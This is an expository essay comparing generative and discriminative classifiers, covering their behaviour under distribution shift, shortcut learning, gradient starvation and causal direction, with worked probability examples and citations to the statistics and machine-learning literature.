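# Do Concepts That Describe a Whole Category Generalize More Safely Than Concepts That Only Separate It from Others?

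## What is the difference between describing a category and drawing a boundary around it?

In statistics, machine learning and the psychology of concepts, there are two broad ways to learn a category from examples. A learner can learn what the members are like, such as the shape of cats' ears, the size of their bodies and the colours of their fur. Or it can learn only what separates the members from the other things in the examples, which for cats and dogs might be just the snout. Both ways can sort cats from dogs well enough, but they give the learner different information. This difference matters most when the learner meets something that looks like neither the cats nor the dogs in its training data (the examples it learned from).

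It is partly right to expect a fuller description of a category to be safer, since a learner that models whole cats should be able to detect when something isn't a cat. A little arithmetic shows where this expectation fails.

### Two kinds of learner

The class-conditional density p(x|y) is how probable an input x, such as a photograph or a patient's test results, is among members of category y. The posterior p(y|x) is the probability that the input belongs to category y, given x. The two can differ greatly. A learner trained only on cats and canaries may label a fur hat "cat" with near certainty because fur is much more common on cats than on canaries, even though the probability that a cat looks like a fur hat is about zero.

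Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

Here p(y) is how common the category is, and p(x) is how common the input is overall, which is the sum of p(x|y) p(y) over all the categories.

A generative learner estimates p(x|y), the density of inputs within each category, and then classifies by Bayes' rule. A discriminative learner models p(y|x) directly or learns only the decision boundary, the line or surface where the preferred label changes. Christopher Bishop's textbook *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006) treats the boundary-only version as a separate approach because it yields labels without probabilities. A generative learner can also produce synthetic inputs by sampling from its densities, which a learner that has only the boundary can't do. This ability, described in Bishop and Lasserre's *Generative or Discriminative?* (2007), gives the generative approach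 its name.

Why would anyone throw the densities away? Mostly because they are hard to learn and a classifier may not need them. Ng and Jordan, in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2001), quote the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's advice to solve the classification problem directly and "never solve a more general problem as an intermediate step". *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* has a nice picture of the waste involved. One category's density has two humps, and the hump farther from the boundary has no effect at all on the posterior. A generative learner spends data and effort on that hump, and its labels are no better for it. (Ng and Jordan also found that the generative approach can get by with fewer examples, so the advice has its limits.)

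### An input at x = 10

In an example simple enough to work out by hand, each input is a single number from one of two equally common categories, "minus" and "plus". The inputs in each category follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1, centered at −1 for "minus" and +1 for "plus". We assume that a generative learner has learned all of this exactly.

The density of such a bell curve with centre m is proportional to exp(−(x − m)²/2). Divide the plus density by the minus density, take the logarithm, and nearly everything cancels:

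log odds = [(x + 1)² − (x − 1)²] / 2 = 2x

The boundary is at x = 0. At x = 1, the centre of the plus category, the odds in favour of plus are e², or about 7 to 1, which seems reasonable given how much the two curves overlap. At x = 10, the odds are e²⁰, or about 485 million to 1.

But 10 is nine standard deviations from the centre of the plus category. A member of that category would land that far out about once in nine quintillion draws, so it is reasonable to conclude that the input came from neither category. The odds favour plus so heavily only because the input is even less likely under the minus category, whose centre is eleven standard deviations away. Bayes' rule compares only the two categories here, so "neither" gets no probability.

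The learned densities are exactly right and the posterior follows from Bayes' rule, so the overconfidence does not come from a mistake in learning. Logistic regression, the standard discriminative counterpart of this model, also treats the log odds as a straight line in x, and with enough data it would learn the same line, 2x. The learner that describes both categories perfectly is therefore as overconfident at x = 10 as the learner that only draws a boundary.

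*Confidence estimation in Deep Neural networks via density modelling* (2017) identifies this fault in linear classifiers. If confidence grows with distance from the boundary, remote points are always assigned to one class or another with near certainty. The paper instead compares a point's distances to the members of each class, because a point at infinity is about equally far from all of them. A generative learner that uses bell curves also compares distances, but it squares them first. At x = 10, the distances to the two centres are 9 and 11, which are fairly similar. Their squares are 81 and 121, and the gap between the squares keeps growing as x moves out.

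The generative learner has p(x), which the boundary lacks. It is about 0.24 at x = 0 and about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ at x = 10. *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* recommends using p(x) to detect new inputs on which predictions may be poor, which it calls novelty detection. But someone has to build that check. Because p(x) is the same for both categories, it cancels out of the odds, and a system that relies only on the posterior never uses it.

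This difference matters for a common safety measure, the "reject option", which hands an input to a human whenever the larger posterior falls below some threshold. With a 99% threshold in this example, the system hands over everything between about −2.3 and 2.3, which is roughly 90% of ordinary inputs, yet it labels x = 10 itself. The label is most doubtful at x = 0, which is also the most typical input. A check on the density would accept x = 0 and flag x = 10.

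If the check flags x = 10, the system still has to predict something. In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) derive the prediction that minimizes the worst-case error. The system should weight its learned posterior by the probability that the input belongs to the training domain, and divide the remaining weight equally among the labels. At x = 10 this gives odds very close to 50–50 instead of 485 million to one. The rule is cautious because the derivation assumes the worst case outside the training domain. It also requires a good estimate of whether the input belongs to that domain, which is much harder to get for photographs or text than for points on a number line.

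The example also favours the generative learner by giving it the correct densities. If the minus category's standard deviation is widened from 1 to 1.25 and nothing else changes, the odds at x = 1 still favour plus, by about 4.5 to one. At x = 10, however, they go from 485 million to one in favour of plus to nearly 5 to one in favour of minus. This modest change can reverse the answer because, far from the data, the answer depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the tails.

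If the learner's family of models only allows equal spreads, it can't represent the widened category. Statisticians call this misspecification, meaning that the true distribution lies outside the family the model can represent. Misspecification can also cause errors close to the data. Bishop and Lasserre generated two horizontally stretched categories and fitted them with circular bell curves, using 200 points per category with only two of them labelled. The purely generative fit put the boundary at right angles to the correct one.

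### What can change between training and use

An input is off-distribution if it comes from a different distribution than the training data. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution a system was trained on and the one it is used on. The symbols above help sort these shifts, because different shifts change different terms in Bayes' rule.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while p(y|x) stays the same. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, give the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on older ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a vision system trained on daytime images and then used at night.

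In label shift, the categories change in frequency, but their members look the same as before. For example, disease rates may differ between two hospitals while the symptoms don't. *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* describes a correction that divides each posterior by the category's frequency in training, multiplies it by the category's frequency in the new population, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of cancerous and healthy X-rays gives a scan a 90% chance of cancer. In a population where one person in a thousand has cancer, the corrected probability is just under 1%. The correction works for any learner that outputs posteriors, generative or not, but a learner that outputs only a boundary has no posteriors to correct.

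Other shifts are harder to handle. The meaning of the inputs can change, as when a revised treatment protocol alters which patients go on to which outcomes. The appearance of a category's members can also change, as when a new scanner produces different images of the same disease. This second change is a particular problem for full descriptions, because the p(x|y) that a generative learner has learned is now out of date.

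Butler and colleagues warn that in healthcare several of these changes usually happen at once, and that the statistics alone may not reveal the cause. In their hypothetical example, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital. Investigators see that the input data look different and reweight the training data to match, which barely helps. The actual cause is that the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, and the correct solution is to calibrate the measurements.

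Researchers who build benchmarks tend to use a coarser division. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets for testing systems under realistic shifts, separates new domains from changed subgroup mixes. With a new domain, the test data come from a source absent from training. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) describes a set of tissue slides with training images from three hospitals and test images from a fourth. With a changed subgroup mix, or subpopulation shift, the same groups appear in the training and test data but in different proportions.

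CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, is a standard subgroup test. The task is to tell whether a person has blond hair, and very few of the blond people are men. Blond men, the smallest group, make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, or 0.9% (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Change is Hard*). A system can do terribly on a group that small and still have excellent average accuracy, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the system does worst.

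### Core features and shortcuts

In CelebA's training data, being a man predicts not being blond. A feature like this, which predicts the label in training but not after the distribution shift, is called a shortcut, or spurious feature. A core feature makes something a member of the category and keeps predicting the label after the shift. Here, the core feature is hair colour.

In a toy demonstration for *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, because it had learned the locations instead of the shapes.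 It's hard to call this an error of learning, since nothing in the training pictures showed that the intended rule was shape rather than location. They also report that networks trained on ordinary photographs can miss a cow on a beach because they have learned to rely on grass to recognize cows.

Yang and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show where a shortcut enters. They split an input into its core features and an attribute a, such as the background, and the posterior breaks into three factors:

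p(y|x) = [p(core|y) / p(core)] × [p(a|y, core) / p(a|core)] × p(y)

The left-hand factor is the evidence from the core features, which they assume carries over to the new setting. The middle factor is the evidence from the attribute, and p(y) is the category's frequency. Suppose cows make up half the training data, and grass appears behind 90% of the cows and 10% of the other animals, regardless of their core features. The absence of grass then divides the odds of "cow" by nine. If the animal's body gives odds of 5 to 1 in favour of cow, a beach background changes them to 9 to 5 against. If the background carries no information at the seaside, the odds should stay at 5 to 1.

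Any learner that matches the training distribution perfectly makes this mistake, including generative learners. The training pictures of cows contain grass, so a full description of them includes grass. Any advantage generative learners have in avoiding shortcuts must come from how much weight they give the core features.

### Three things "safer" can mean

In the plainest sense, a system generalizes safely if it gives the right answer after the shift, such as calling a cow on the beach a cow. Accuracy on shifted data measures this, and worst-group accuracy is a stricter measure.

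Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, consider a cat-and-dog classifier that receives a picture of an airplane. Neither label is correct, so the safe behaviour is to recognise that the input is unfamiliar. They argue that many popular detection methods instead measure uncertainty about which label applies, which is a different quantity. A blurry animal that could be a cat or a dog is familiar, but its label is uncertain. The classifier may be confident about the airplane, despite never having seen anything like it, if the picture happens to share whatever features separate cats from dogs. In the number-line example, the blurry animal corresponds to x = 0 and the airplane to x = 10.

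"Safer" can also mean that a concept stays reliable under an optimizer, a process that searches many candidates for the one with the highest score. Ordinary inputs run into a concept's errors by chance, but an optimizer favors any error that raises the score. In this toy case, a search for the number with the highest posterior probability of being in the plus category never ends, because a larger number always scores higher. Maximizing the category's density instead leads to x = 1, its most typical member. With a realistic learned density, the search might well find a high-scoring input that doesn't belong to the category.

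Doing well on one of these counts is weak evidence of doing well on the others. Li, Kumar and Pathak cite earlier studies in which robustness to adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to fool a classifier, did not carry over to distribution shift.

Systems that act can fail by optimizing for a shortcut. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses the term in its title for this failure, in which a trained system acts competently in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. This can happen even if the designers specified the goal perfectly, unlike what *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls goal misspecification, where the training objective itself is wrong.

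Shah and colleagues illustrate it with a flight-booking assistant that learns a customer's preferences from her past choices. The customer, Alice, dislikes high prices and night flights, but dislikes stopovers even more. In both examples the assistant sees, she took the only non-stop flight, which flew at night and wasn't the cheapest. The assistant searches for weights on cost, stops and night flying that would predict those choices. Alice's real weights are −1, −5 and −3. The assistant finds 1, −5 and 2, which fit both examples equally well but imply that she enjoys expensive night flights. It then books the highest-scoring flight from a new list, which is the worst one available by Alice's own preferences, so a broken assistant that picked at random would probably have done better.

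## What does statistical theory say for each kind of learner?

Statisticians have compared the two kinds of learner since the 1970s, mostly on how many examples each needs and how low its error eventually gets. These questions are narrower than which kind is safer. The answers depend on how well the generative learner's assumptions match the data, and with real data nobody knows that in advance.

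### When the generative assumptions are right

In *The Efficiency of Logistic Regression Compared to Normal Discriminant Analysis*, Efron (1975) studied the situation that suits a generative learner best, where the two categories actually follow normal distributions with different centres and the same spread. This is the number-line example extended to any number of features, where a feature is one measured property of the input, such as a patient's blood pressure. The generative method, normal discriminant analysis, estimates the centres and the shared spread, then calculates the boundary from them. Logistic regression, its discriminative counterpart, estimates the boundary directly.

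With unlimited data, both methods find the best possible boundary, so Efron compared how quickly they get there. With a finite sample, each makes somewhat more errors than the best possible rule, and this excess shrinks as the sample grows. Efron measured the efficiency of logistic regression as the excess error of discriminant analysis divided by that of logistic regression, for very large samples. An efficiency of 0.5 means that logistic regression needs twice as many examples to do equally well. Efron found that logistic regression was typically between one half and two thirds as efficient as discriminant analysis.

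Lee and Wang, in *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?*, reprint Efron's figures and add some for the support vector machine, which looks for a boundary with a wide margin and has no probability model at all. These are the efficiencies for two equally common categories:

| Distance between centres (standard deviations) | Lowest possible error | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | Smooth support vector machine |
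|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.9% | 0.899 | 0.762 | 0.925 |
| 3 | 6.7% | 0.641 | 0.541 | 0.678 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.343 | 0.290 | 0.371 |

The number-line example is the top row. Logistic regression falls further behind as the categories move apart because it learns mostly from examples whose label is in doubt, which become rarer. Discriminant analysis can also use examples on the far side of a category, since they help locate its centre. Modelling the far side helps here only because the learner is given the correct shape of the curve in advance, whereas it looked like wasted effort in Bishop's picture of the two humps.

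These ratios can correspond to small differences in error. With five features, 100 training examples and centres three standard deviations apart, Lee and Wang's large-sample formula gives an error of about 7.4% for discriminant analysis and about 7.8% for logistic regression. McLachlan and Byth (1979) worked out expected error rates for the same normal setting and also concluded that logistic regression isn't much worse.

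More modelling isn't always better in this table, either. The smooth support vector machine, which squares the usual penalty for examples on the wrong side of the margin, beats logistic regression in every row even though it models no probabilities.

### When they are wrong

Ng and Jordan dropped the assumption that the generative model is true. To keep the comparison fair, they paired learners that choose from the same family of models but fit them differently. The generative learner maximizes the joint probability of the inputs and labels. The discriminative learner either maximizes the probability of the labels given the inputs or minimizes the number of mistakes on the training set.

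Their main pair is naive Bayes and logistic regression. Naive Bayes treats the features as independent within each category. A naive Bayes spam filter, for instance, counts how often "free" appears in spam and how often "prize" does, and ignores the fact that the two words tend to appear together. Its log odds are a sum with one term for each of the n features:

log odds = log [p(T) / p(F)] + Σ log [p(xᵢ|T) / p(xᵢ|F)]

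T and F are the two categories and xᵢ is the i-th feature. With yes/no features, the log odds are a weighted sum of the features in both naive Bayes and logistic regression. Naive Bayes must compute its weights from the counts, while logistic regression can use any weights.

Because of that freedom, a discriminative learner that minimizes mistakes finds the best linear boundary when it has unlimited data. Naive Bayes also ends up with a linear boundary, which can't be better than the best one. So the discriminative member's asymptotic error, the error it approaches as the data grow without limit, is no higher than the generative member's. This argument applies to a learner that minimizes mistakes directly. Logistic regression in practice maximizes a likelihood instead, though Ng and Jordan treat the two versions as interchangeable in most of their discussion.

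Logistic regression can get close to its limiting error with a number of examples of order n, the number of features, and in the worst case it needs that many. Naive Bayes may need only order log n, because it only estimates frequencies. The chance that a frequency estimated from k examples is off by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2ε²k), which shrinks exponentially as k grows. There are 2n frequencies to estimate, one per feature in each category, so the bound on the chance that any of them is off is 2n times as large. Increasing k by an amount of order log n is enough to offset that factor.

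Suppose there are 1,000 features and we want a 95% chance that all 2,000 frequencies are within 0.1 of the truth. By this bound, 565 examples from each category are enough. With a million features, 910 are enough.

Accurate frequencies don't guarantee accurate labels, though. The log odds are a sum of n terms, so small errors in the terms can add up to an error of order n√(log n / m), where m is the number of training examples. The label comes out right only if the true total is usually farther from zero than that. Ng and Jordan therefore assume that a fixed fraction of the features carries information about the label, which makes the true total grow in proportion to n as well. They also need the total to stay reasonably close to its average, which follows if the features are independent within each category and is otherwise a further assumption. Finally, neither category can be vanishingly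 rare, and no feature can be almost certain to be present or absent.

The log n result does not follow when these conditions fail. For example, if only ten of a million features carry any information, errors in the other 999,990 terms can outweigh the signal.

When the conditions do hold, naive Bayes should have lower error on small training sets because its error is already near its limit, and logistic regression should have lower error on large ones because its limit is lower. Ng and Jordan tested this on 15 datasets from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public benchmark collection. Eight had continuous features and seven had discrete ones, and the tasks included recognizing handwritten digits and predicting whether a Boston neighbourhood's house prices were above the median. For each training-set size, they averaged the error over 1,000 random splits into training and test data.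 The predicted pattern mostly appeared. In some cases logistic regression never caught up, which they attributed to the datasets being too small.

Efron found a modest advantage for the generative method and Ng and Jordan found a potentially enormous one because they studied different generative methods. Efron's discriminant analysis estimates how every feature varies with every other feature, and it can't compute an answer without about as many examples as features. Naive Bayes, which Ng and Jordan studied, ignores those relationships. It learns from fewer examples because its description of each category is cruder, which is a problem for the idea that a fuller description generalizes better.

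### How reliable are the two regimes?

Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”*, found that the two-regime pattern, in which the generative learner does better with little training data and logistic regression does better with more, is not very reliable. By their count, the original experiments failed to show logistic regression ahead in the end on two of the eight continuous datasets and four of the seven discrete ones. When they reran all 15, the two regimes appeared on all eight continuous datasets if the generative learner ignored relationships between features, but on only six if it modelled them. The two regimes appeared on three of the seven discrete datasets.

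They also tested the generative learner's assumptions on the continuous data. Of the 235 features in those eight datasets, 234 failed a test for normal distribution within each category. Despite this, the generative learner often performed better on small samples.

Xue and Titterington simulated 16 datasets with two features and 1,000 examples each, so that they knew the true distribution. When the data matched the generative learner's assumptions, it beat logistic regression at every training-set size they tried. When the data were heavily skewed, logistic regression ended up ahead, but there was no convincing sign that the generative learner had approached its own limit faster. A crossover therefore seems to require data that violate the generative learner's assumptions, but only moderately.

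They also question pairing naive Bayes with logistic regression. Naive Bayes assumes that features are independent within each category and logistic regression doesn't, so when naive Bayes loses, the cause may be that assumption more than generative learning. On the continuous datasets, the generative version that modelled the relationships between features beat logistic regression on small samples and roughly matched it on large ones.

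They conclude that there is no general criterion for choosing between the approaches on a real dataset. The choice depends on whether one has more confidence in one's model of p(y|x) or in one's model of the inputs and labels together. This is of limited practical help, but the simulations support it. A generative learner makes stronger assumptions about the data, and it does well when those assumptions are roughly right.

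### Newer models, same kind of test

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, extended the theory from two categories to any fixed number. They also analysed logistic regression as people train it in practice, with the logistic loss instead of a direct count of mistakes. Under assumptions much like the original ones, they again proved order log n for naive Bayes and order n for logistic regression.

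They then took seven vision networks that other researchers had trained, froze them, and trained only a final classifier on their features to sort small photographs into 10 or 100 categories. Naive Bayes approached its own limit faster in every case, but it beat logistic regression on small training sets in only about half of the experiments, mostly with networks that had learned from labelled or captioned images. In the other experiments, the limit it quickly reached wasn't good enough to beat logistic regression.

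The theorem probably explains little of these results. A key step is an upper bound on the probability that the log odds land near zero. With the constants measured on the 10-category task, even the most favourable network would need more than 150,000 features before that bound fell below 1 and became informative. The networks produce a couple of thousand features at most. The theory predicts the right direction, but it doesn't explain the speed that Zheng and colleagues observed at these sizes.

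Text is a harder test because a generative learner has to model whole sentences. In *Revisiting Text Classification in the Era of Transformers*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran 2,835 experiments on nine datasets, with tasks such as judging the sentiment of a film review. They trained all the models from scratch, and all were transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The discriminative model read a text and output a label. The most straightforwardly generative model, an autoregressive one, learned to predict each word from the label and the preceding words. It classified a text by computing how probable the text was under each label. A diffusion model learned to restore texts from which words had been removed, with the label included as part of the text. The researchers also tested a masked language model, which learns to fill in a few blanked-out words.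 They call it "pseudo-generative" because it doesn't quite model p(x|y), the probability of a text given its label.

The results depended on the size of the network. With one layer, every method performed close to chance on small training sets, and only the discriminative model improved much with more data. With six layers, the results followed the classical pattern, with the diffusion model ahead on small training sets and the discriminative model ahead on larger ones. With twelve layers, the autoregressive and diffusion models performed best on small training sets, but the masked language model performed best on large ones, where the theory predicts that the discriminative model would. Kasa and colleagues suggest that learning to fill in words acts as a kind of built-in pretraining. If so, modelling the input can help even when labels are plentiful, provided the network has enough capacity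 to learn the classification task too.

These theorems and the accompanying accuracy comparisons all assume that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. They can show which learner makes better use of a small sample, but not which one to trust when the distribution shifts. Kasa and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold under such a shift.

They did run one test in which they deleted or replaced words at random and measured how much of the text they had to change to lower a model's score by 10%. With twelve layers, the diffusion model's score fell that far when about 54% of the words were deleted, compared with 51% for the discriminative model and only 38% for the autoregressive model. Replacing words with random ones gave the same order, at 36%, 32% and 29%. The discriminative model ranked between the two generative ones, so you can't infer much about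 how a model handles noise from the fact that it is generative. The diffusion model has an advantage here because it is trained to repair damaged text.

### Which probability survives a shift?

To say anything about a shift, we need to know which parts of the old distribution still hold in the new one. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) argues that this depends on which variables cause which.

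In causal prediction, the input is a cause of the label. One example is predicting how a cell will splice its genetic messages from the genome sequence. Species differ in their genomes, but the splicing machinery is much the same, so p(y|x) should hold even when p(x) changes. In anticausal prediction, the input is an effect of the label. For example, a person's decision to write a 7 leads to hand movements that leave a mark on paper, and a program that reads the digit infers the decision from the mark. In this case p(x|y), the way people write a 7, should stay the same even if 7s become more common.

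Both cases assume that the mechanism turning causes into effects is independent of how common the causes are, so if one changes, there is no reason to expect the other to change. In anticausal prediction, the posterior depends on both the mechanism and the category frequencies through Bayes' rule, so a change in either can change the posterior. Schölkopf and colleagues therefore recommend modelling p(x|y) first when the input is an effect, then using Bayes' rule to get the posterior. This is about the clearest argument in the literature for using a generative learner under shift.

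Suppose a symptom appears in 90% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. The likelihood ratio, p(x|y) for the sick divided by p(x|y) for the healthy, is 9. In a training set of 10,000 people, half of them sick, 4,500 sick people and 500 healthy people have the symptom, so the posterior probability of disease given the symptom is 4,500 out of 5,000, or 90%.

If the same system is used in a town where 1% of people are sick and the disease looks the same as before, 90 sick people and 990 healthy people out of 10,000 will have the symptom. The posterior is 90 out of 1,080, or 8.3%. The likelihood ratio is still 9, but a system that keeps reporting 90% is wrong about most of the people it flags.

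A generative learner can keep its p(x|y) and put in the new base rate (the category's frequency in the new population). A discriminative learner can also reach 8.3%, using the correction for label shift described earlier. Its 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which equal the likelihood ratio because the training categories were equally common. Multiplying them by the new prior odds of 1 to 99 gives 1 to 11, or 8.3%. So a discriminative learner still has the likelihood ratio, which is the stable quantity, as long as its original probabilities are accurate. In the text experiments by Kasa and colleagues, the discriminative model's probabilities were well calibrated (they matched the observed frequencies) at every training-set size, while the masked language model needed a lot of data to become well calibrated.

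Both learners need the new base rate. Schölkopf and colleagues show that learners can sometimes estimate it from the inputs alone, even if nobody has diagnosed the people in the new town. In this example, 10.8% of the town has the symptom. If the unknown base rate is b, then 0.9b + 0.1(1 − b) = 0.108, so b = 1%. This method works only if different mixes of categories produce different mixes of inputs. It fails with three diseases and a single yes/no symptom, for example, because many mixes of the three diseases would produce the same 10.8%.

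### The same numbers with the arrow reversed

The same numbers can also describe a case where the input is an exposure that causes the disease, such as contact with a toxic chemical, instead of a symptom. In the training set, half of the people were exposed, and 90% of the exposed and 10% of the others are sick, which gives the same table of counts as before. In the new town, 10.8% of people were exposed.

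If the chemical is as toxic in the town as anywhere else, an exposed person's probability of disease is still 90%. The base rate there is 18.6%, not 1%. Applying the label-shift correction here would wrongly put an exposed person's risk at 8.3%.

These two cases look the same in both the training data and the new inputs. A generative learner and a discriminative learner would both fit the training data perfectly, but neither would have a basis for choosing between 8.3% and 90%. A modest number of diagnoses from the new town would show which case applies, since a base rate of 1% is easy to tell from one of 18.6%. Otherwise, someone has to know which way the causation runs. Schölkopf and colleagues discuss methods that can infer the direction from data on two variables, but these depend on extra assumptions, such as that the effect equals some function of the cause plus independent noise.

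Generative learners' advantage under shift depends on the category causing the input and on that mechanism staying the same. Describing the category in more detail doesn't establish either condition, which seems to me the main limit on the theoretical case for these learners.

Many real problems mix the two directions. A doctor predicting heart disease may know that a patient smokes, which is a cause, and has chest pain, which is an effect. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) handles such inputs by separating the cause features from the effect features. Users must know beforehand which features are which. The paper defends this requirement by arguing that the common assumption of covariate shift, under which p(y|x) stays fixed while the inputs change, already carries untestable causal assumptions, which people usually leave unstated.

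Even when p(y|x) stays fixed, a learner may estimate it poorly for new inputs. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that a learner with limited data tends to pick a simple function that fits well where the training inputs are dense. If the new inputs fall somewhere else, the learner may never have had a decent estimate there.

A causal model helps with this in principle. *Generalization in anti-causal learning* (2018) considers a model that gives the exact effect of every cause on a finite list. A system can interpret a new effect by running the model on these causes until one produces that effect. This works even for effects unlike any in the training data, whereas a function trained to predict causes directly from effects may fail on them. But the argument assumes that the causal model is already known and correct for every cause on the list. Learning such a model might itself be hard, as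 the paper notes.

The mechanism can also change, as it does with the new scanner and the cows on the beach. Then p(x|y) changes, and in general p(y|x) does too, so neither learner can safely reuse the conditional probability it learned.

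## Why might modelling the whole input keep a learner from relying on a shortcut?

Any learner that matches the training distribution will use a shortcut that carries extra information, as the grass behind a cow does. But learners also rely on shortcuts they don't need. In CelebA, hair colour determines whether someone is blond, so the person's sex adds no information once the hair is visible. Discriminative learners trained on these photographs still use the person's sex. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that the best possible predictor for such a task ignores the shortcut, even on the training distribution. The training procedure must then be at fault, and a generative learner, which trains differently, might avoid the problem.

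### How the training signal runs out

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces a loss, a number that measures how badly the network fits the training examples. With two categories, the usual choice is the logistic loss, also known as cross-entropy:

loss = log(1 + e^(−m))

Here m is the margin, which is positive when the network scores the right label higher and grows with its confidence in that label. The steepness of this curve, 1/(1 + e^m), determines how strongly an example affects the weights. It falls from 0.5 at m = 0 to 0.1 at m = 2.2 and 0.007 at m = 5, so examples that the network already classifies correctly and confidently have almost no further influence.

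Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, and the core feature and the shortcut both give the right label every time. If the shortcut is easier to learn, it accounts for most of the growth in the margins. Once the margins reach 5, the examples' total pull towards the core feature has dropped from 500 to about 7, and the learner hardly develops that feature any further. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and describes frequent features starving rarer ones of gradient.

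Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, trained a small network to separate two crescent-shaped clouds of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that followed their shape. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line just barely worked, the network used only the horizontal position, and its boundary ran very close to some of the points. Neither longer training, a different optimizer nor the standard methods for preventing overfitting restored the curved boundary.

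They also proved a version of this for a simplified, very wide network with two interacting features. Strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. They note that this isn't always bad, because ignoring weaker features can prevent overfitting if the dominant one still works after deployment.

If the shortcut is right for only 900 of the 1,000 examples, a large signal for learning the core feature remains. A learner using only the shortcut does best with a margin of ln 9, or 2.2, on those 900 examples and −2.2 on the other 100. Each of the 900 then pulls with a strength of 0.1, and each of the 100 with a strength of 0.9. These pulls total 90 in each direction on the shortcut's weight, so it stops growing. But all 1,000 examples pull the same way on the core feature, with a total strength of 180, down from 500 at the start.

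So a network with enough data should eventually learn the core feature, and Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) found in *Complexity Matters* that it does. In one set of experiments, the core feature was the parity of ten inputs (whether an even or odd number of them equal −1), and the shortcut was the parity of four others, which is much easier to learn. The network took longer to learn the core feature when the shortcut was simpler or more strongly correlated with it, and the delay rose abruptly once the correlation passed a threshold. But even when the two features agreed 99% of the time, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly.

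Those networks received fresh examples throughout training. When the dataset was limited, networks that learned the core feature more slowly also performed worse at the end of training. Qiu and colleagues also found that the networks represented the core feature and the shortcut in largely separate groups of neurons, and kept the shortcut even after learning the core feature. This helps explain why retraining only the last layer on balanced data often works well. A classifier that relies on a shortcut may also have learned the core feature but given it too little weight.

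The optimizer may matter as well. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis in which gradient descent on the full dataset favours shortcuts, while the noisier version that uses small random batches favours core features.

### When the shortcut is the cheaper fit

Classifiers trained on finite data still end up relying on the shortcut, even though 180 units of signal remain. Puli and colleagues studied why, using 1,000 training examples with 300 inputs each. One input was the label itself, which made it a perfect core feature. Another was a shortcut that matched the label 90% of the time, multiplied by 10 to make it more prominent. The other 298 were random noise.

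Logistic regression classified every training example correctly, with a loss of around one billionth. When the researchers tested it on data where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing, even though one of its inputs was the answer.

When a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent on the logistic loss gradually approaches the max-margin solution, which is the smallest set of weights (by sum of squares) that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Getting a margin of 1 takes a weight of 1 on the core feature but only 0.1 on the shortcut, because the shortcut is ten times as large. The squared weights are 1 for the core feature and 0.01 for the shortcut.

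The shortcut gets about 100 training examples wrong, but the learner can still fit them by using the noise. Each example has its own random pattern across the 298 noise inputs, so a combination of small weights can correct the exceptions without affecting the other examples much. These patterns don't help on new examples, where the classifier was right about 90% of the time when the shortcut worked and about 30% of the time when it didn't. The learner should have learned the core feature from the exceptions, but it mostly memorized their noise. Puli and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the shortcut is large enough, the exceptions are few enough and there are enough noise inputs. It can happen even when there are more training examples than inputs.

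They propose a loss that penalizes margins that are too large or too small, which pushes every example towards the same margin. A shortcut can't provide equal margins, because it helps on some examples and hurts on others. They prove that in their linear setting, with more examples than inputs, a classifier with equal margins uses only the core feature. Such losses also reduced reliance on shortcuts in several image and text tasks.

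A learner trained this way avoids the shortcut even though it is still discriminative and doesn't model the input. This is some evidence against the idea that safety comes from describing the whole category.

### What modelling the input changes

Li, Kumar and Pathak argue that generative learners can't stop learning once they have found a shortcut. A classifier's loss is close to zero once it can identify a cow from the grass around it. A generative learner's loss also depends on how well it predicts the legs, the horns and the rest of the picture, so it has to keep learning about the core features.

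They measured this on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments. The task is to detect toxic comments, and mentions of demographic groups act as shortcuts. They calculated the size of each training example's gradient and averaged it separately over the majority group and a minority group of toxic comments about Black people. In the discriminative model, the majority's average quickly shrank to almost nothing, while the minority's started high and eventually decayed too. In the generative model, the two groups had similar gradient sizes throughout training, and both grew slightly.

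That fits the starvation explanation, but we can't tell from a gradient's size what the model is learning. A generative model can always make a text a bit more probable, for example by learning more about its spelling or punctuation, so its gradient would stay large even if it had nothing left to learn about toxicity.

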